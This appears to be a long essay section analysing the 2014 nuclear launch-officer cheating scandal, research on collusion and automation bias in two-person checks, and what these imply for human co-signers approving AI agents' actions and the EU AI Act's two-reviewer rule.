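On 3 February 2014, less than three weeks after the Air Force announced the cheating at Malmstrom, a senior enlisted sailor reported a similar scheme at the Navy's nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The Navy trains sailors there to run the reactors that power its submarines and aircraft carriers. The suspects were experienced sailors who had returned to Charleston as instructors and had to requalify, according to HeraldNet's *Navy probes alleged cheating on nuke reactor training*. Garamone (2014) reported in *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* that about 30 of the site's 150 watch-standers were under investigation.

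The only reason Adm. John Richardson, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, gave for the sailor's report was that the sailor "recognized that this was wrong" (Military Times, *Navy probing alleged cheating on nuke reactor work*, 2014). Wong and Gerras mention in *Lying To Ourselves*, a study of dishonesty in the US Army, that someone had offered the sailor answers to a test. If he turned them down, he could report the cheating without exposing any of his own. A deputy at Malmstrom whose commander had already corrected a test paper was in a worse position, because reporting the commander could also expose the deputy.

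The timing probably mattered as well. Four days earlier, the Air Force had raised its count at Malmstrom to 92 officers and said that more than half of them were suspected only of knowing about the cheating. Anyone in a nuclear job who followed the news would have learned that they could lose their post for staying silent, and that investigators might soon look at other sites. The Navy did not say whether the news influenced the sailor.

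But Charleston is a poor example of a place where people reported each other. A Navy investigation found that the cheating there had gone on for at least seven years, compared with two years of messages at Malmstrom. Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, describes a "Pencil File" of past exams and answer keys that most likely went missing between 2004 and 2006 and then circulated among sailors on one of the training ships. PBS's *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (2014) reports that the Navy decided to expel at least 34 sailors and that 10 others were under criminal investigation. Everyone who used the file or knew of it had apparently kept quiet for most of a decade.

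If officers at Malmstrom had been just as likely to report cheating, at a rate of one report in seven years, the chance of no reports in two years would have been e^(−2/7), or about 75 percent. More people were involved at Malmstrom, roughly 100 against 44, but if the rate rises in proportion, the chance is still about 52 percent. A rate based on a single report is very uncertain, but it does mean that the lack of reports at Malmstrom doesn't prove missile crews were unusually loyal to each other.

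Cheating also occurred on a Navy submarine, where crew members lived much closer together. The USS Memphis lost about 10 percent of its crew to disciplinary measures in 2010 after a cheating ring was discovered, the Press Herald reported. Cheating rings formed on a submarine, at a training site and in a missile wing, but only the missile wing organized its work around crews of two.

### A pair or a network?

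Most of the evidence that crew partners covered for each other comes from other times and places. Weeden served at Malmstrom but left years before the first recovered message. Edward Warren served during the relevant years but at a different base, and the instructor who spoke to Time did not name his base. None of them described what crew partners did at Malmstrom between 2011 and 2013. The officers whom Holmes's team interviewed were closer to the events, but they talked about helping "teammates", a word that includes far more people than a crew partner.

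The cheating that investigators documented at Malmstrom took place across a network of officers. In the first exchange they found, one officer sent answers to 16 others, at most one of whom could have been the sender's crew partner at the time. The help also seems to have gone both ways, which looks more like trading among equals than a commander helping a beginner. Of the 32 officers in the Holmes report who had sent material, 28 had also received some.

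Wilson said the people at the center had believed "I'm going to help somebody". He may have been right, but the four librarians had refused to talk to Holmes's team, so he had little evidence of their motives. They could just as well have wanted answers in return, or popularity.

People who blame crew loyalty can reply that the network grew out of the crews. A deputy whose commander corrected the first few tests would learn early that officers shared answers, and might later see little difference between a hint from a commander and a text from a friend. Similarly, one former officer told Time that a crew's two officers were "a team in the capsule" and that a squadron's five capsules were a team as well. Faced with tests that required perfect scores, he said, they would "bind together" to meet the challenge.

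This is plausible, but groups can learn to share individual tests without working in pairs. Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers about how Army units coped with more compulsory training than they had time for. One captain said that a nine-person squad would choose its smartest member to take an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name. Having too many tasks and a rule that everyone must complete each one was enough to make the squad do this. The officers tended to begin by insisting that they were honest, and usually talked for about 20 minutes before hinting otherwise. Investigators who asked missile crews directly about cheating would have had trouble getting past that first answer.

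The Air Force could have tested the crew explanation by comparing the list of implicated officers with its crew rosters. Suppose 190 officers formed 95 crews and 91 were involved in the cheating. If partners had no influence on each other, both officers would have been involved in about 22 crews. A much higher number would suggest that officers drew their partners into the cheating or covered for them, although partners also belonged to the same squadron and might have had the same friends. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to check whether crew partners were both involved more often than other pairs of officers from the same squadron.

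## Whether the cheating weakened control over the missiles

Officials said from the first day that the cheating had not endangered the missiles. James called it "a failure of some of our airmen" but not "a failure of the nuclear mission", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *(Another) Air Force scandal*. The reporter asked whether the mission could be sound if the people carrying it out were not.

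Control over the missiles could have failed in three ways. A crew might not have known how to do its job, two partners who knew the rules might have broken one together, or, in the worst case, two partners might have tried to launch a missile without orders. There is a fair amount of evidence about crews' competence, and two documented cases bear on partners breaking a safety rule. The public accounts of the scandal describe no attempt or plan by an officer to launch a missile without authorization.

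### The official assurance and its critics

James told reporters that the nuclear system was "full of checks and balances", including several kinds of test and regular inspections by outsiders. At the Department of Defense briefing in March, Wilson said the leaked test material had never put the safety or security of the force at risk. He added that Malmstrom had continued its mission without interruption, although it had borrowed crews from the other two bases. Chuck Hagel, the Secretary of Defense, ordered reviews of the nuclear force, but his press secretary said at a Department of Defense (2014) briefing on 23 January that Hagel considered the force the finest in the world.

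One objection is that the tests checked whether officers were competent to check each other, since the two-person rule counts only officers who can recognize a wrong act. If an officer had copied the answers, the wing could not tell whether it had two competent people in the launch center or only one. Fujii-Takamoto questions how proficient the force could be, and thinks the number of officers who cheated suggested "a broader lack of readiness".

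Ten officers also mishandled secrets by texting or receiving a classified test answer without safeguards, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Outsiders don't know what the answer was, so they cannot judge what an adversary might have learned from it. Wilson may well have been right that it did no harm, but the officers who received the answer had not reported it.

The silence was a third failure, because the Air Force relies on colleagues to report people who may be unfit for nuclear work. It has more to do with who stays in the missile force than with how crews perform on a given day.

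### Whether crews knew their jobs

Most of the former officers who spoke to NPR had admitted cheating, but Weeden, Edward Warren and others agreed that most launch officers knew what they were doing. They said crews still got the procedures right in monthly simulator sessions, where instructors watched and nobody could pass along answers. These officers had an interest in defending their own competence, but their account fits the results of the unannounced retest, which about 96 percent of the force passed.

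Wilson gave no simulator figures in March, though. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the poor inspection at Minot a year earlier had included some marginal performances in the launch simulator. Minot then took 17 officers off watch. They had presumably been passing their monthly written tests, or they would have been removed already. If so, the inspection found weaknesses that the written tests had missed, which supports James's point that the Air Force did not depend on one test. It also suggests that crews' skills were uneven at a wing where investigators found no cheating.

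Outside reviews were much less useful for finding things that officers wanted to hide. After Pentagon advisers issued a favorable review in April 2013, Gen. Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, emailed other generals that nothing he had heard pointed to "a larger, hidden problem", according to Burns. His spokeswoman later explained that he saw the review as mainly about organization, not about personnel and attitudes. That is a reasonable defense of the review, but it also means the review is weak evidence of what crews did when nobody was watching.

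### The failed inspection of August 2013

Several reports on the cheating mentioned that Malmstrom had failed a safety and security inspection the previous August. The failure was due to the wing's security forces, not its launch crews. Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test*, an Associated Press story based on an internal Air Force review, explains that the security forces could not quickly regain control of a missile silo after a mock takeover. The review called this a "critical deficiency" and blamed it mainly on insufficient training, starting with the guards' lack of familiarity with complex exercises.

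Stanley, who commanded the wing at the time, said his people "were off by a matter of seconds" and had never seen an exercise run the way the inspectors ran this one. Nine days after the failure, he fired the officer in charge of security. The wing passed a repeat of the security portion in October, and Welsh told reporters that it was rated "excellent" on a nuclear readiness inspection in November.

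The August 2013 inspection failure is therefore no evidence that launch officers were incompetent. It matters because Malmstrom's guards failed a drill, and officials point to the guards outside a launch center as one of the remaining protections when something goes wrong inside.

### Blast doors left open while a partner slept

Launch officers may take turns sleeping during a 24-hour watch, but only while the blast door is closed. CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules* quotes the safety rule, which requires both officers to be awake and "capable of detecting an unauthorized act" whenever the door is open or a visitor is inside. The rule is meant to keep two people watching when an outsider could get in. In 2013 the Air Force punished two crews for breaking it.

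At Minot in April, one officer opened the door to take a food delivery from the site's chef while the other was on an authorized sleep break, according to Fox 13's *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (2013). The first officer received a letter of reprimand and lost $2,246 a month in pay for two months. The other admitted to similar misconduct "on a few occasions" and received a letter of admonishment. KSL's summary uses the phrase "numerous times" instead, but the milder wording comes from the Air Force's spokesman.

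At Malmstrom in May, a maintenance worker noticed the deputy asleep with the door open and reported it. The deputy at first denied it, but later confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged her to lie. The commander forfeited "$3,045 in pay for two months", according to CBS News, and faced a board that could force him out of the service. The deputy received a letter of reprimand.

The Air Force disciplined both partners in each case, and the officer who slept at Minot had broken the rule before. A crew could hardly make a habit of leaving the door open while one officer slept unless both accepted it. Either case could still in principle have been one person's lapse, because a sleeping officer cannot object to an open door.

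The Malmstrom case goes further, because the deputy's denial protected both her and her commander. It is the clearest documented example of one crew partner there covering for another during the period when officers were texting test answers. But the claim that the commander took part in the lie rests on the deputy's account, and she had a reason to share the blame.

Officials told the Associated Press that other violations had gone undetected, and veterans said open doors were common. The Air Force's spokesman said these were the only disciplinary cases of the kind in at least two years. Forty-five crews stood watch every day, which adds up to nearly 33,000 watches in two years. If crews had broken the rule on one watch in 100, a rate invented for illustration, they would have committed about 330 violations, and the Air Force would have punished fewer than 1 percent of them.

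Lt. Gen. James Kowalski, Wilson's predecessor at Global Strike Command, said that "if we know they're doing it they'll be disciplined for it". Commanders would usually know what two people did in a closed room only if one of them talked or a visitor noticed. At Malmstrom, a visiting maintenance worker reported the crew. The worker did not take launch officers' tests, so reporting the crew did not risk exposing past help on one.

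Kowalski saw the violations as a problem of discipline. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) offers another explanation. When a security rule gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers will defeat it, for instance by propping open a locked door. An officer who followed the blast-door rule had to wake a tired partner to let in a meal or a maintenance team. Breaking the rule to let the partner sleep was a small kindness, like pointing out a wrong answer on a test.

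### When safeguards weaken each other

The Air Force said neither open door had compromised the missiles' security, "due to the multiple safeguards and other protections in place". An intruder would first have had to get past armed patrols, cameras and a controlled entrance. But Blair thought the violations were serious, because an intruder who reached the launch center might get secret codes. Replacing those codes could temporarily disable much of the nuclear force.

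The other safeguards are reassuring only to the extent that they work independently. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned whether they do in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites. He warned against trying to protect these sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 simply by adding more guards. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages in which he describes three ways that extra protection can backfire.

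One is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component. Sagan's example is an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures destroy the other engines. Each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing on a flight, and the aircraft needs only one to fly. A second engine lowers the chance of a crash from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, but a third raises it to 1.2 percent.

Sharing test answers could produce a common-mode error in a launch crew, because two partners who copied the same answer might both not know the same procedure. Suppose an officer normally overlooks one in 10 of a partner's slips. If one slip in 20 involves a procedure that neither officer ever learned, and the partner always misses those, the share overlooked rises from 10 to 14.5 percent. The pair is then a weaker check than it seems, though it still catches most slips.

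Sagan's second problem is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to make up for it. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. He argued that managers approved the fatal launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 partly because they trusted a backup seal, which the cold had weakened along with the main one. A crew that left its door open because it trusted the guards upstairs would have made a similar mistake. Blair told the Center for Public Integrity that on his last watch at Malmstrom, in 1974, security officers with dogs caught the cook, the facility manager and the security chief above him. "Everybody was high," he said of the people upstairs. The base had no records that old, so the story rests on his memory.

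Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there was no public data on how strong these effects were. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a lone guard who is 75 percent effective, and assumed that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed that the result changes greatly if each added guard instead lowers it by 15 percent of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

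| Guards | No shirking | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 0% | 91% |

A second person helps in every column, and even on Sagan's assumption, adding people starts to hurt only with the third. Shirking is therefore a poor argument against working in pairs. But partners shouldn't be treated as independent, since on Sagan's assumption a pair fails 16 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if they were. Bunn also pointed out that a larger guard force can make a two-person rule possible, and he recommended measuring these effects in exercises.

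Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Common-mode errors made security worse as the number of guards grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error. The simulation used assumed relationships instead of field data, so it shows that Sagan's reasoning is coherent but not how large the effects are at a real base.

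### Whether two partners would join in an unauthorized launch

A launch requires both officers to act, while either one alone can catch a mistake. Inattention can lead an officer to overlook a mistake but not to take part in a launch, which is a deliberate act. Even two willing officers would lack the president's encrypted orders, which is why the Flathead Beacon story calls a rogue launch "a far different matter" from an attack on a silo.

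Sharing test answers is weak evidence that an officer would join in an unauthorized launch. The officers who shared answers could expect better careers and their friends' gratitude, and many thought the practice harmless. An unauthorized launch would offer neither reward and could kill enormous numbers of people. Loyalty would also be less likely to keep officers silent, because those who might shun a colleague for reporting a copied test would have good reason to thank one who stopped a launch.

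The cheating was also too common to single anyone out. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an officer who cheated would join in a launch is

P(willing | cheated) = P(cheated | willing) × P(willing) / P(cheated)

The first term on the right cannot exceed 1. If 91 of 190 officers were involved in the cheating, P(cheated) is about 0.48, so learning that an officer was involved can at most roughly double the chance that he or she would be willing. If one officer in a million were willing, at most about two in a million of those who cheated would be. If nearly everyone at Malmstrom had taken some help, investigators could learn even less from the cheating.

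This calculation does not show how rare such willingness was to begin with, but Sagan's earlier book on nuclear accidents gives some grounds for confidence. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that the military had met the demands on it during the Cold War, including never permitting unauthorized use, "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", though he also thought it had done less well than people knew.

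The Air Force tries to keep dangerous people away from the missiles through the Personnel Reliability Program. For that program, the officers' silence about the cheating at Malmstrom is more worrying than the copied answers. Officers who kept quiet about cheating might still have reported a colleague who talked of launching a missile. But the program also depends on reports of less dramatic signs of trouble, such as drug use or a mental health crisis, and friends might hide those out of kindness. To judge that danger, it would help more to know whether the crew partners of the three Malmstrom officers in the drug inquiry knew about the drugs than to know how many officers shared test answers.

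## What models and experiments show about two people checking each other

Two checkers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their checks are independent, meaning that one person's failure does not make the other's more likely. Missile crew partners had taken the same course, used the same manuals and spent the same 24 hours in a bunker, so their checks were unlikely to be fully independent even if neither ever covered for the other.

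### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose each checker wrongly approves a bad action with probability *q*, and their failures have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the failures are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that the two always fail together. The chance that both wrongly approve is

*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*²

In a fraction *r* of cases, the two checkers either both fail or both succeed, and they fail with probability *q*. In the rest, they are independent, so both fail with probability *q*².

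If each checker misses 10 percent of errors, two independent checkers both miss 1 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5 percent. The second checker then catches 45 percent of the errors the first misses, instead of 90 percent.

Sharing the task can also make each person less careful. If each fails 30 percent of the time, and their failures have a correlation of 0.2, the pair fails 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for one careful person working alone. The last column of the table shows how high each partner's failure rate can rise before the pair does worse than that one person.

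| Correlation | Pair fails, if each fails 10% | Pair fails, if each fails 30% | Break-even failure rate for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 13.2% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 17% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% |

The correlation can also be slightly negative if the partners have different blind spots. A deputy fresh from training may notice things a commander stopped seeing years ago, while the commander catches beginners' mistakes. If each misses 10 percent of errors, the correlation can fall as low as −0.11, at which point no error gets past both.

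The correlation between two people's failures can vary with the kind of error. If two officers have agreed to leave the blast door open while one sleeps, neither will object to it, but each might still catch the other throwing a wrong switch.

### Three ways a second checker adds little

When partners collude, both *q* and *r* are close to 1 for whatever their agreement covers. Better training does not help, because the partners may already see the violation.

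Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for what Sagan called shirking. It raises *q*, but the partners may be entirely honest and their lapses may still be independent. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three trying to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without checking them enough. It raises *q* for each person and probably also *r*, because both partners rely on the same machine. If an alarm fails to sound, both have the same reason to think nothing is wrong.

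All three can leave the same record of two people approving a bad action. To tell them apart, an investigator must find out whether each partner saw the problem, how hard each one looked, and whether the misses cluster in cases where the machine was wrong. Laboratory studies can separate them more easily because the experimenter decides who gains from an error and what the machine displays.

### A supervisor who can be paid to keep quiet

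In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole modeled collusion between a supervisor and a worker who are employed by the same owner. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker wants kept from the owner, for example that the job is easier than the worker admits. The supervisor cannot invent evidence but can hide it, so the worker has a reason to offer money or a favor in return for silence.

If the supervisor's silence is worth 10 to the worker and the owner pays the supervisor 3 for a report, any favor worth between 3 and 10 makes both of them better off than an honest report would. The owner can prevent the deal by paying at least 10 for a report, or by changing the worker's terms so that silence is worth less than 3. But larger rewards are expensive, and a worker with less at stake may have less reason to work hard.

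The earlier model of an officer's decision to report took the reasons for silence as given. In Tirole's model, the person with something to hide can give the other person more reasons to stay silent. Crew partners didn't need money for this, since each could report the other and could offer not to in return for the same. Tirole assumes that the two sides keep their bargain. Launch officers could not have enforced such a bargain in court, but they worked together often enough to have many chances to return a favor or withhold one.

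The Air Force's move to pass-fail grading in 2014 resembles the owner's second remedy. An officer heading for a passing 93 no longer gained anything if a partner pointed out the wrong answers, but one heading for a failing 87 still did.

### Pairs who profit from the same lie

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested whether people lie more when a partner shares the profit. They put participants in Germany into pairs, with 20 pairs in each version of the experiment. The first player rolled a die in private and typed in a number. The second player saw that number, then rolled a die in private and typed in a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

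Honest players would report a match in one round out of six, but these pairs reported one in 81.5 percent of rounds. A separate group of 36 people, each playing both roles alone, reported matches in 55 percent. Other versions of the experiment changed what the second player stood to gain. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often players reported a real mismatch as a match, assuming they always reported real matches.

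| Version | Matches reported in 20 rounds | Mismatches reported as matches |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 3.3 | 0% |
| Both players earn the matching number | 16.3 | 78% |
| Second player earns €1 for any match | 12.2 | 53% |
| One person plays both roles | 11.0 | 46% |
| Second player earns €1 whatever happens | 8.3 | 30% |

The last row is especially relevant to crew commanders who corrected their deputies' tests. The second players in it gained nothing from a match, yet they lied in nearly a third of the rounds where lying would help the first player. When Weisel and Shalvi changed the first player's pay instead of the second's, the number of matches changed by almost as much, although only the second player could complete a match. The second players seem to have cared how much their partners earned.

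The players could not talk, but some pairs still reached an understanding. Five first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners claimed a match every time. Only five of the other 15 second players did. In one pair, both players reported fours for five rounds. The first player then reported another four, but the second reported a six, giving up that round's money. Weisel and Shalvi interpret the six as a hint that the pair could be claiming more. Such a hint would be collusion in the sense used for missile crews.

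The experiment measures joint dishonesty for a shared profit, not how well people check each other, because neither player could see the other's die or had any duty to report a lie. Generosity may explain part of the difference between pairs and single players, since a lie in the paired game paid two people instead of one.

Later studies suggest that the first result was unusually strong. Wouda and colleagues repeated the main version and found a similar pattern but a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 123 versions of 21 tasks, with 10,923 participants. In the paired die game with equal pay, the average second player claimed a match in 52 percent of rounds, still about three times the rate expected from honest reports.

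Leib and colleagues compared all 21 tasks on a scale where 0 is honesty and 100 percent is the largest profit a group could make by lying. The average was 36 percent. The figure was 33 percent for the paired die game and only 9 percent for a task in which group members solved number puzzles and reported their own scores. The puzzle task is more like a proficiency test than the die game is, but all 17 versions of it came from a single paper, so the low figure may reflect how those researchers ran it.

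The combined data also give a rough value for *r*. In the die game with equal pay, 17.9 percent of first players reported a six every time and 33.1 percent of second players claimed a match every time. Both happened in 12.1 percent of pairs, compared with the 5.9 percent expected if partners had no influence on each other, which is a correlation of about 0.34. Some of this probably comes from differences between experiments, since a version that tempted first players to lie would have tempted second players too. If checkers who each fail 10 percent of the time had the same correlation, the pair would fail 4.1 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, though people may be more alike in dishonesty than in overlooking mistakes.

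Lying also increased as the game went on. Pairs whose first player opened with a six later scored 52 percent on the scale, compared with 20 percent for other pairs. An honest first player would also open with a six one time in six, and the second player could not tell whether a six was honest. A new deputy whose commander offered help on the first test had much clearer evidence that the commander was willing to cheat.

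In recent years, some research on dishonesty has been retracted or alleged to rest on faked data, and some replications have failed. Leaving out any one version of a task changed the average that Leib and colleagues found by less than a percentage point. About a third of the papers they used were unpublished, and those showed roughly as much lying as the published ones. A 2025 experiment with schoolchildren, also titled *Collaborative Dishonesty*, found that children were more likely to cheat when they benefited together than when each won stickers alone.

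### Two officials with a veto

In the die game, one player could make an honest match impossible to verify but could not stop the other from lying. When two people must both approve a decision, however, either can veto it. For this reason, many organizations require two officials to approve a decision, which they call the four-eyes principle.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora 2011) tested the principle with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A briber could send up to 12 points to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could refuse the bribe, keep it and do nothing in return, or keep it and do the briber a favor. The favor gave the briber 16 points, took 4 from the official and took 24 from outsiders. In some sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in others the loss came out of a donation to Doctors Without Borders.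 The same people played together for ten rounds.

Some bribers faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. The two officials first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they disagreed even after that, the corrupt deal did not go through.

Lone officials completed 25 percent of possible corrupt deals. If two officials, each with a veto, had decided independently and been as corruptible as a lone official, that figure should have fallen to around 6 percent, but it rose.

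| | Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | Two officials, splitting the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt deals completed | 47% | 42% |
| Both in favor on the first vote | 24% | 22% |
| Split on the first vote | 32% | 39% |
| Split votes that ended in a corrupt deal | 73% | 53% |

Nearly all of the increase in completed deals came from officials who first voted no and then changed their minds. If any objection in the first vote had vetoed the deal, two officials would have completed 22 to 24 percent of deals, about as many as one official. This comparison is approximate, because the officials knew that a first vote wasn't final, and earlier conversations could have affected later votes.

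Even the first votes were not independent. Their correlation was about 0.33 in the version where each official received the full bribe and about 0.2 in the version where the officials split it. Both officials were looking at the same bribe, and both would have found a large one more tempting.

Schickora also read the messages and found that about one in eight of the 132 statements mentioned harm to other people, while more than half were about how to keep the bribes coming. Officials who mentioned the harm usually got a reply about future profits. The unnamed instructor who spoke to Time remembered commanders making much the same argument to junior officers.

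It is less clear that talking caused the increase. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, found no significant difference in behavior between pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate and pairs who could not. Seeing the other person's vote may therefore have been enough to change some minds in Munich, though Horten's study is weak evidence because it was a student's seminar paper.

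Two-person approval can sometimes reduce corruption. In a bribery game where two people on the briber's side had to agree on the payment, the rule made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

Schickora's experiment tests collusion. The officials knew what they were approving and could easily spot a bribe. Corruption was more common with two officials than with one because pairs were better at keeping up a profitable relationship with the briber. A veto is useful only if at least one of the two still wants to use it after hearing from the other.

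### Two people watching a machine

Participants in the monitoring experiments were supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, and they had nothing to gain from an error. When they failed, it was because they had not looked or had trusted the machine over their own instruments.

Skitka first measured how much an automated aid changes what one person notices. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch gauges and press a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that signaled when to respond, and they knew that it could be wrong but the gauges and map could not. The aid failed to signal six events that required a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these events, and students without it missed 0.2.

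Students who had the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. The aid helped whenever it was right, but people became worse at noticing the events it left out. It also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.9 of them on average, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake.

The next experiment added a second person. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as a pilot and a co-pilot who were both responsible for monitoring the system. The pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. Again the aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

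Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, students working alone and in pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in what appears to be the published account of this experiment, in *The International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

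The experiment was large enough for its null result to rule out independent checking. A person who misses 1.85 of six events misses 31 percent of them. Two people watching independently, each with that rate, would both miss about 9.5 percent, or 0.6 of the six events. With 48 crews of each kind and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop from 1.85 missed events to 0.6. It could have failed to detect a reduction of less than about 0.7 of an event, so the second person may have helped a little.

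Two explanations fit the formula. The partners may have missed the same events because both were relying on the aid, which would make *r* close to 1. Or they may have missed different events but paid less attention because they had a partner. In that case, each would have had to miss about 56 percent of the events instead of 31 percent. The experiment demonstrates automation bias in pairs, but it cannot show how much social loafing contributed, because the researchers scored the crew and not each partner's attention. The multiplication problems could also have distracted the co-pilots.

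Skitka also told crews one of three things: that they could check the aid's instructions, that they must check them, or that people tend to trust such aids too much and make two specific kinds of error. Only the last group followed significantly fewer wrong instructions, 2.6 out of six compared with 3.8 for those told they could check. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect. None of this helped people notice events that the aid had missed, which is harder because nothing on the screen prompts a check.

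A parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in crews of two, so professional experience does not eliminate it. The study did not test pilots working alone, so it does not show whether a second pilot reduces the bias.

Other researchers designed experiments to measure loafing itself. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 participants three tasks modeled on a chemical plant's control room, including cross-checking a highly reliable automated process. Some had sole responsibility for the cross-checking, and others shared it. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments that compared people working alone with people who had a partner. According to its subtitle, four eyes see no more than two "if everyone turns a blind eye."

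These experiments are suited to studying loafing because people with and without a partner face the same machine, so any automation bias that comes from the machine alone should affect both groups equally. If people check less often when they have a partner, the partner's presence is the likely reason. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* also tested whether feedback on each person's own performance would help. Such feedback could plausibly reduce loafing, because a person can no longer hide a lack of effort behind the team's result. It would do little about collusion, since partners who have agreed to ignore a violation can both still appear to be working hard.

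### From laboratory games to launch officers

The players in the dishonesty games were mostly strangers, and little was at stake. In the original die game, one randomly chosen round determined the payment, so lying could earn a player at most €6. The Munich participants made about €14 on average, plus €4 for showing up. Launch officers had more at stake, because cheating could advance their careers or end them.

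It isn't clear whether this difference would make officers more or less likely to cheat than the players. When Weisel and Shalvi ran the die game again in Britain, doubling the payoffs did not change the amount of lying. In the larger set of games where partners decide one after the other, Leib and colleagues found that each extra dollar a group could earn went with 1.3 percentage points more dishonesty on their scale. But they included only games in which nobody could be caught and punished. An officer had more to gain than any of these players and much more to fear, although that fear may have faded after two years of undetected texting.

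One version of the British experiment was closer to what the Air Force changed. Every player received an extra £2 in every round, whether or not the numbers matched. The gain from matching stayed the same, but the pairs lied somewhat less. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. People may be less willing to lie when they still get something if they fail. If so, letting officers retake a test without losing their place on watch could reduce cheating even if high scores still bring rewards.

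People who sign up for experiments may also be unusual. On the scale that Leib and colleagues used, groups scored 47 percent in laboratories but 13 percent in the field, where researchers approached people who had not volunteered. Almost all the field studies still used artificial games, except for one study of pairs of restaurant diners who had received too much change.

The Air Force had screened its officers for reliability. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* describes experiments in which researchers sorted people by how well they followed rules in a separate task and later paired them for the die game. Pairs of rule-followers scored 16 percent and pairs of rule-breakers 41 percent, according to Leib and colleagues. Screening for this trait could therefore make a large difference, but even the rule-followers lied. Some officers may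 also have seen helping a teammate as one of the rules.

The Munich games probably underestimate how much personal relationships affected launch officers. The players knew each other only through a computer, for less than 90 minutes. Officers lived and worked with the same people for years, so loyalty and the fear of being shunned would have been much stronger.

Very few of the games give one player the job of checking another. In one of the 21 tasks, a player rolls a die and claims to have hit a target number, and a partner then checks whether the claim is true. Before the check, the first player can offer the partner money, which the partner receives only by approving the claim. This puts the partner in nearly the same position as Tirole's supervisor. In another task, two people sit side by side and grade each other's 50-question quizzes, and higher scores earn more money. These two designs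 come closest to a commander reading a deputy's test, but they account for only five of the 123 versions that Leib and colleagues combined.

The monitoring experiments need less adjustment. Students who overlooked a silent alarm had no career or friend to protect, yet a second person did not help them much. Launch officers had better training and far more reason to pay attention, but their watches lasted 24 hours, and almost nothing happened on most of them.

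## What the case implies for two people who must approve an AI system's actions

Launch officers had to catch each other's errors. Co-signers are two people who must both approve an AI system's action before the system can take it. Their job is slightly different, because they look for the system's errors and each is a backup for the other. An organization might use co-signers with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running code, sending messages or changing files. A co-signer would see a request, such as emailing a document or deleting a folder, and approve or refuse it.

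### A legal requirement for two reviewers

The EU's AI Act requires two people to check the results of one type of AI system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognize people from a distance without their active involvement, for instance by comparing a face on a security camera with a database of photographs. Under the Act's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization may act on a match only if at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Commission, the category excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as well as face scanners that people must step in front of at a stadium gate.

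The law exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law. That could exempt many of the uses in which a false match would do the most harm.

The requirement is not yet in force. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the date for this group of systems is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. EU legislators postponed the requirement partly because the technical standards were not ready.

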